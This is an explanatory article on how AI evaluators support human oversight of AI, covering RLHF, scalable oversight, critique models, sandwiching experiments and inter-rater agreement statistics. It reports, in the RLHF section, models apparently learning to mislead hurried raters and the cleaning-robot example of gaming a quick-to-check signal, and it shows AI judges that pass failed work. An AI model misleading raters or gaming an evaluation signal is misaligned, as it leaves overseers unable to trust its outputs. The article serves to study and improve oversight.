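# AI evaluators and human oversight: what agreement and disagreement between evaluators tell a human supervisor

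## Why people use AI to judge AI outputs

An AI evaluator is an AI model that grades, checks or criticises AI output. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, use AI evaluators to train and test new models and to monitor them in use. People did this work first and still do much of it. They give part of it to AI evaluators because some outputs are too hard for a person to check and there are too many to check by hand. A supervisor who relies on AI evaluators has to decide how far to trust their verdicts, and in particular what to conclude when two evaluators agree or disagree.

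### How human ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Developers can pay people to write ideal answers for it to imitate. But in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that writing answers is costly, and that a good answer alone doesn't show how it compares with a worse one. Rating answers is quicker, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and human raters (people who grade AI outputs, alone or with AI help) score them or pick the better of two. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

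Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the reward model exists because training needs more scores than people can affordably supply. The reward model is an AI evaluator by the definition above, so RLHF has used AI to grade AI from the start. People have since left more of the grading to AI.

Human ratings also serve as tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one.

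### Good answers and answers that look good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Developers want correct answers, but training optimizes for the approval that the reward model predicts. Raters with a few minutes per answer miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that learns from their ratings has the same weaknesses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of the method, concludes that a model in training can gain by exploiting the difference between what is good and what people rate well.

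Wen and colleagues tested how RLHF on two small models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, affected human raters' judgments of their outputs. In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Raters approved more outputs from the models after RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the outputs' correctness barely changed. Raters also accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24 points in the reading task and 18 in the programming task.

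That result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of gaming. When they fixed the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

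Human raters misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the reading questions and 31 percent of the programs even when the models had not yet gone through the disputed RLHF training. The reading task had two options, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. The time limit was deliberately harsh, but raters are also hurried when a developer has a great many answers to rate.

### Too hard to check, too many to check

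Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI when people alone cannot check its outputs well enough, or cannot check enough of them. The term first referred mainly to the difficulty of checking enough outputs, but its use has shifted towards the difficulty of checking them well.

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which was concerned with limits on human attention. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's owner cares about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for every training run. The designers therefore use a signal that is quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*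 (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, so people may lack the ability to judge the work. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both problems under scalable oversight.

Google DeepMind's researchers use a separate name, "amplified oversight", for the difficulty problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues define its aim as feedback on a single output that is as good as the feedback of a person who understood all of the system's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, add that this does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations. Most recently, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that the work should let weak overseers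 give good incentives to strong AI systems during training.

Two of DeepMind's examples show how an output can be too difficult or too long for a person to judge, and how these problems overlap. In the first, a person tries to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Extra time would not help a beginner much. The second is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could check it given a very long time, so it is "too hard" mostly because it is too long. A second AI model can make the job quick for a lawyer by pointing to a flaw in a few lines.

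One reason people use AI to judge AI outputs is the volume of those outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online raters checked the facts in single sentences written by Google's Gemini models, at about 25 sentences an hour each. At that pace, one person needs most of an hour to check a twenty-sentence answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. Its evidence is mainly about software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and the paper cites an OpenAI researcher who describes having no choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced.

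It matters whether a method is meant to help with hard cases or with the volume of outputs, because a method that helps with one problem can make the other worse. Asking a person to read an AI's criticisms before ruling may improve the ruling on a hard case, but it can also give the person more to read. An AI model that grades every output handles the volume, but it may be no better than a tired human rater on hard cases.

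### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a learning system its real score only a small fraction of the time, so that it would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict that score. Three papers in 2018 proposed using AI in the judging itself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then learns from the combined answer, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues) proposed using models trained on simpler tasks to help people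 rate the next model. For example, a person grading an AI-written fantasy novel would use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters.

These were proposals more than findings. The debate paper's experiment used an image classifier as the judge, and the experiment on splitting questions used a hand-coded algorithm in place of a person. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was still no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although plain AI grading is common.

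Leike and colleagues base their scheme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because someone who sees only the word "yes" has to work the problem out to know whether it is right. Adding an explanation helps, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. People who supervise AI evaluators face the same difficulty when an evaluator returns only "accept" or "reject".

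### Three jobs for an AI evaluator

A judge is the person or AI model that gives the final verdict on an output. An AI evaluator may assist a human rater, who remains the judge, or replace the rater and become the judge. It may also be one of several parties that argue before a human or AI judge.

Jain and colleagues used the same fact-checking model in all three roles. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and returns a rating. As a replacement for human raters, it rated 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the average human rating and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several raters. When the model served as an assistant, raters saw some or all of its working. In one condition, they saw two versions of its working, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was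 not.

### Right and wrong, and how sure

In that comparison, a rating was "right" if it matched the reference label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. (Many papers call it the gold label or ground truth.) Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from human raters they describe as high-quality. They found that the AI model matched those labels more often than ordinary online workers did, which is a narrower finding than "AI beats humans at checking facts". Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test in a set, 34 tests on average. For the reading questions, they used the answers of three to five people who had no time limit. Reference labels can be wrong, and their errors affect every accuracy figure based on them.

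An evaluator can disagree with the reference label in two ways: it can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). In medical testing, by contrast, "positive" usually means that the test found something wrong. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between the two kinds of error. If one summary in ten contains an error, an evaluator that accepts every summary is 90 percent accurate but catches none of the errors.

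In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 summaries, 100 contain a wrong figure. An AI evaluator accepts 20 of those 100 and rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 875 summaries it accepts, 2.3 percent are wrong, down from 10 percent in the full batch. It also rejects 125 summaries, more than a third of which are correct.

Calibration is how well an evaluator's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated evaluator is 80 percent confident on each of a hundred cases, it is right on about eighty. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common rating. This measure was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the model was right 60.5 percent of the time. But an evaluator can be calibrated without being accurate. If it is 60 percent confident about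 everything and right 60 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the bad cases.

### One wrong figure, two evaluators

Suppose a medical trial gives a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. Twelve people on the drug and twenty on the placebo have a stroke, so the risk is 6 percent with the drug and 10 percent without it, a reduction of 40 percent. An AI model summarises the trial and writes that the drug cut the risk of stroke by 60 percent, which is actually the share of the risk that remains. The editor of a health website, who has not read the trial report, asks two AI evaluators whether the summary is accurate. Evaluator A accepts it and Evaluator B objects.

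One of them may have made a mistake. In this case A did, by giving a false positive, but the editor cannot assume that whichever evaluator objects is right, because 45 of the 125 rejections in the invented set of a thousand summaries above were of correct summaries.

The criterion may also be vague. "Accurate" might mean that the main message is true, which it is, since fewer people on the drug had strokes. It might also mean that every number is right. A and B could each have applied a sensible reading of the same instruction. If so, the editor needs to rewrite the instruction, because replacing A or B would not solve the problem.

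Reasonable judges can also differ even when the instruction is clear. The 60 is wrong on any reading, but suppose the summary had given the correct 40 percent and left out that this meant 4 patients in every 100. One careful doctor would pass it and another would call it misleading, and a panel of experts asked for a reference label might split the same way. The editor would then need a policy on how to report risk.

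The editor cannot distinguish these situations using only the two verdicts, though the disagreement does show where to check. If B's explanation identifies the figure and the line of the trial report that contradicts it, the editor can settle the matter in a minute with a calculator.

Suppose instead that both had accepted the summary. As with a correct summary, the editor would have had no disputed line to look up and no prompt to open the report. If B has the same error rates as A and makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to accept a summary reduces the share of wrong summaries among those accepted from 2.3 percent to about half a percent. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, the reduction is smaller, and if A and B miss exactly the same wrong figures, there is no reduction. The editor can't tell from the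 two acceptances how correlated the errors are, so somebody has to check a batch of summaries that both evaluators passed against the trial reports.

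## AI assistants for human evaluators

Instead of giving only an "accept" or "reject", an AI assistant can help the editor of the health website by writing a critique of the summary, listing the relevant evidence, suggesting a verdict with reasons, or answering questions in an open conversation. The editor is still the judge in each case, but what they have to judge depends on the kind of help they get.

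A critique points to particular flaws, such as a fall from 10 percent to 6 percent being described as a 60 percent reduction when it is 40 percent. The editor has to check whether each alleged flaw is real and whether it matters. They also have to decide how far to look beyond the list, because a critique doesn't show what the assistant missed.

A list of evidence might be the lines in the trial report that give the number of strokes in each group. The editor compares the groups, does the arithmetic, and must judge whether these are the right lines and whether the source is reliable. This is more work than reading a critique, but the editor has no ready-made conclusion to rely on. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues found that evidence without verdicts helped human raters most.

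A suggested verdict takes the least time to read, and the editor only has to decide whether it is right. Reasons can help the editor decide, but an assistant can produce fluent reasons for a wrong verdict.

In an open conversation, the editor chooses the questions and can do some cross-examination, such as asking for a quotation or repeating a question in a fresh chat to see whether the answer changes. But the editor must also judge what to ask, which answers to believe and when to stop. Someone who has never thought about the difference between the risk that remains and the risk the drug removed is unlikely to ask about it.

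### Finding flaws and inventing them

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. The models critiqued short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Human raters had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people trying to write good summaries, or from people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

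Raters with the assistant listed about 50 percent more flaws. Because they might have been copying false ones from it, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the lists. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent for unassisted raters. Raters found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The assistant therefore helped raters find more real flaws with little change in the share of bad criticisms, though assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

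Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap between these abilities closing as models grew. This suggests that even large models may have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques, so the lack of a serious criticism is weak evidence that an output is sound.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and these ratings were the human feedback. Planting the bugs made the ratings more dependable, because a contractor who doesn't know where a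 bug is can't easily tell that a critique has missed it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. The researchers also tested critiques on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a human rater had already noticed. On those, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63 percent of comparisons. They preferred the critique of a person working with CriticGPT to that of a person working alone in 60 percent.

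CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted comments, and the resulting critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented ones.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. The model wrote 28 candidate critiques, and a program chose the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. A missed bug may lead a human rater to accept a wrong output, while an invented bug may lead the rater to reject a correct one, so the right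 setting depends on which mistake does more harm.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6 percent of them. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and the reviewers had read its objection before they decided.

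Most of these results are about finding flaws, but a supervisor ultimately needs correct verdicts. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report experiments that measured verdicts directly. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model gave no significant help. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get suitable solutions, while the critic had one attempt at each solution. I would not read this as a limit on critics in general, since the critic was an early model and the paper did not study the effect of more computation.

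McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Because every rater reads the same critic, the new biases would be consistent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a possible example from a very small feasibility study. Four people who read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper could easily fall this way by chance. But if a shared critique does pull raters together, their agreement comes partly from the critique, and a supervisor should not count it as four separate opinions.

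### Sandwiching

It is hard to test an assistant on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can tell whether it helped. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then check how well the non-experts did.

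The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human experts. They have a capable assistant they cannot fully trust and no simple way to confirm its answers. In Cotra's example, a group without medical training tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors then review the result. If the non-experts can learn to tell on their own when they have succeeded, their method might still work where no experts exist.

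Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic in 2022. They used answer keys in place of experts, and assisted participants simply chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model. One task used MMLU, which has exam questions at levels from high school to professional. The other used QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the whole story. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition.

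| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored much higher than the model did alone or than they did without it. Participants said that on the exam questions, they asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, and they put each answer option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

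Bowman and colleagues gave several reasons why they did not think the method was ready for more capable systems. They had removed one participant from each task for doing too well. One of them scored 84 percent on the exam questions unaided, which broke the premise that the humans know less than the model. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, help that a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not get. This feedback may not have made much difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

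More worryingly, the participants' confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 percent when they had the model, taking them from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 questions but was right on 81 percent of them.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) returned to the transcripts of these conversations and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

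Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain: people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise deferred to the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100. The model gets 28 of those 40 right, and 36 of the other 60, so it scores 64 alone. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they score 76. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's answers.

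Now suppose a better model gets all 40 of the person's questions right and 50 of the other 60. It scores 90 alone, and the pair also scores 90, because the person copies the model on the ten questions it gets wrong. The strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and scalable oversight is meant for when they mostly don't.

The transcripts don't prove that participants did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also doesn't cover the story questions, where Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. Participants had no time to read the story, so they could not already know what happened in it, but they still beat the model by ten points. They had the text in front of them and could check a quotation in seconds. I think the story result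 is the better evidence that people can supervise a model through conversation when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 online participants answered four two-option questions and could talk to GPT-3.5 before choosing an answer. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, which means a participant who always copied it would have scored 75 percent.

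Participants who talked to the model scored 69 percent, significantly below the 75 percent the model scored alone. A second group, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Their overall improvement was also not significantly larger than the first group's. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but this result comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

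Participants sometimes gave the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, examined 72 such conversations. In 20 of them, the model simply switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or put together the answer from several replies. These successes did not make up for the cases in which participants talked themselves out of a correct answer.

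Recchia and colleagues gave people better conditions in the main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75 percent were correct. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

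The group with the list scored 73 percent and the group without it 74 percent, a difference easily explained by chance. Each person had spent about sixteen hours on research, and on average they did no better than someone who copied every answer from the model.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they read it, and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and trust information that fits what one already believes. Participants' notes support this reading. Several had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that in the model's favour. This inference is reasonable if the search was likely to turn up a contradiction, but a layperson with twenty minutes to research a point of surgery was often unlikely to find one. Confidence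 rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the research did carry some information, but not enough to change participants' minds.

The list of research questions may have failed because the questions were poor. For the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant who worked through the list could have spent most of their time on unhelpful questions.

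These null results cover a narrow set of conditions. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help, on questions with two options, with lay judges and with models that are now old. They did not test multi-turn debate, and they note that expert judges or easier checking might give different results. The main experiment was only large enough to detect a gain of about four correct answers out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The experiments do set a useful minimum standard: an oversight method should beat accepting the answer that the model would have given anyway. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a method had met this standard with human judges and a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

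### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI assistant's view when it is wrong and the person would have judged better without it. Under-reliance means failing to use the assistant's view when it is right. A single accuracy figure can hide both. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research, explains how to detect them by splitting the cases by whether the assistant was right and comparing people's accuracy with and without help in each group.

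Suppose an assistant is right on 80 cases out of 100. A human rater working alone gets 60 of those 80 right, and 10 of the 20 that the assistant gets wrong, for a total of 70. With the assistant's help, the rater gets 72 of the 80 right but only 5 of the 20. The total rises to 77, but over-reliance made the rater get five cases wrong that they would have got right alone, and under-reliance made them get eight wrong even though the assistant had given the correct answer.

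The rater with help also does worse than the assistant, which would have scored 80 alone. A person improves on an AI's verdicts only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This rater corrected five of the assistant's errors but overturned eight of its correct answers, which lowered the score to 77.

Even a careful rater finds it harder to improve on an AI's verdicts as the AI gets better. Suppose a rater wrongly overturns 2 percent of correct verdicts. If the AI is right on 75 cases in 100, the rater introduces 1.5 errors and has to correct more than 6 percent of the AI's 25 errors to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right on 95, the rater introduces 1.9 errors and has to correct more than 38 percent of the AI's five, which are also likely to be difficult cases.

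### Why the pair often loses to its better half

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, it expresses differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

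The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so poor judgment about when to defer directly affected the result.

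Human-AI combinations showed a loss in performance when people had to choose among fixed options. They showed an apparent gain when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Accepting or rejecting an AI's output is a choice among fixed options, so the loss is the more relevant finding here.

Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, with 420 papers and almost no overlap with the first set. They found the same pattern, even though language models can explain themselves and answer questions. People with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on far fewer results, because few of the studies had tested the AI alone. Combinations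 did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea that a person gains little by redoing what the AI already does well.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different model family check more. The two sets of AI judgments agreed closely. The researchers caution that this agreement does not establish accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors.

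This doesn't mean that the human should always leave the evaluation to the AI. A supervisor needs reference labels to tell whether the human or the AI is the better evaluator. The averages also cover very different situations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average performance with and without AI cannot explain why a combination works when it does, and that we should expect some people to be better than others at working with an AI.

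People may also need a chance to learn in which cases an assistant fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but never saw the correct answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

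If the effect is real, it partly explains why adding explanations so often helps less than expected, because raters find an explanation hard to use until they have seen which kinds go with wrong answers. A supervisor could let human raters practise on cases that experts have already settled, but those cases are almost by definition easier to check than the ones for which the raters need an assistant.

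## What agreement between evaluators measures

Researchers need reference labels to check whether an AI evaluator's verdicts are right, but these labels are expensive and sometimes don't exist. Checking whether evaluators agree is much cheaper, so studies often report agreement as evidence that an AI evaluator works. The strength of that evidence depends on which evaluators agree with each other.

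Running an AI evaluator twice on the same outputs shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. Comparing two AI evaluators shows whether the verdict depends on the choice of model. Comparing an AI evaluator with people shows whether it could stand in for them. Comparing people with one another shows how well defined the task is, and therefore how much an AI could be expected to agree with them.

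An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same verdict again under the same conditions, and valid if the verdict is right. An evaluator that accepts every summary it is given, good or bad, is perfectly reliable but not valid. Running an evaluator again therefore tests only its reliability. Agreement between two AI evaluators is slightly better evidence that a verdict is right, but the two may tend to make the same errors.

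Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers and used a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether AI reviewers had found them. The panel was unanimous on 93.5 percent of 4,084 decisions, which makes it unlikely that one model's quirks drove the results. But unanimity can't show how often the models all misread a review in the same way, and the researchers compared their pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper.

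AI evaluators can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had five AI judges score outputs before and after the scoring instructions were clarified without using human labels. After the change, the judges agreed more with each other but not with humans. Some studies also have little human judgment to compare with. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 had no expert check the AI judge, and the median number of experts was three.

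### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. If two evaluators check the same 100 responses, each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 84, their raw agreement is 84%.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 82 | 8 |
| A rejects | 8 | 2 |

Agreement of 84 percent is only 2 percentage points higher than chance would produce. If their verdicts were unrelated, A and B would agree on 82 percent of responses, both accepting 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejecting 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1).

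Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. If each evaluator had accepted 50 responses instead of 90, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

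Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled at random among the cases. In the example, alpha is 0.12, close to kappa. Researchers use alpha when there are more than two raters, when some raters skipped cases, or when the verdicts are scores on a scale, where a 1 against a 5 should count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

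Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two models' answers in a conversation, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

Kappa also has a weakness, since it can be low for a rare verdict even when evaluators nearly always agree. For one question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human raters answered "yes" in only 11.8 percent of cases. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each verdict is, was 0.846. For the 100 responses above, AC1 would be 0.80 and kappa 0.11. Both figures are correct, because A and B mostly agree that responses are fine, which raises AC1, but hardly ever agree on which ones are bad. A supervisor looking for bad responses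 may find the plain count most useful. At least one of A and B rejected 18 responses, and both rejected only two of those.

Kappa and alpha are also unstable when one verdict is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that relabeling one text out of 100 can change alpha dramatically. If A had rejected one more of the responses that B rejected, kappa in the example would have risen from 0.11 to 0.20.

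*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows that raw agreement can be badly misleading when rejections are rare. The study tested whether AI evaluators could replace the people who check BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that tests models' grasp of grammar. The human majority rejected 5.5 percent of the pairs, so an evaluator that accepted everything would have matched the majority on 94.5 percent. The AI evaluators matched it on 93.7 to 95.3 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for a single person. But the AI evaluators found only 9 to 20 percent of the pairs that the majority rejected, while the single person found 47 percent. However, the majority shared only about one in six of that person's rejections.

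### A consistent AI judge that was often wrong

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured reliability and validity on the same cases. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 conversations (episodes) about airline bookings and retail orders, with agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

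The benchmark's scoring program compares the final state of the database and the agent's actions with a correct answer written in advance. A company that deploys such an agent usually has no correct answer, so it may ask an AI judge to read the conversation and say whether the agent succeeded. Im used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and ran it twice on every episode.

The AI judge was reliable, giving the same verdict both times on 98.2 percent of episodes. It passed about 95 percent of episodes, so two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched about 90 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is still around 0.8.

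The AI judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring program on only 56.2 percent of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the program failed, and failed 17 that the program passed. Given their different pass rates, chance alone would produce 53 percent agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.07.

To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The table compares each evaluator's verdicts with the human labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

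| Evaluator | Matched human label | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
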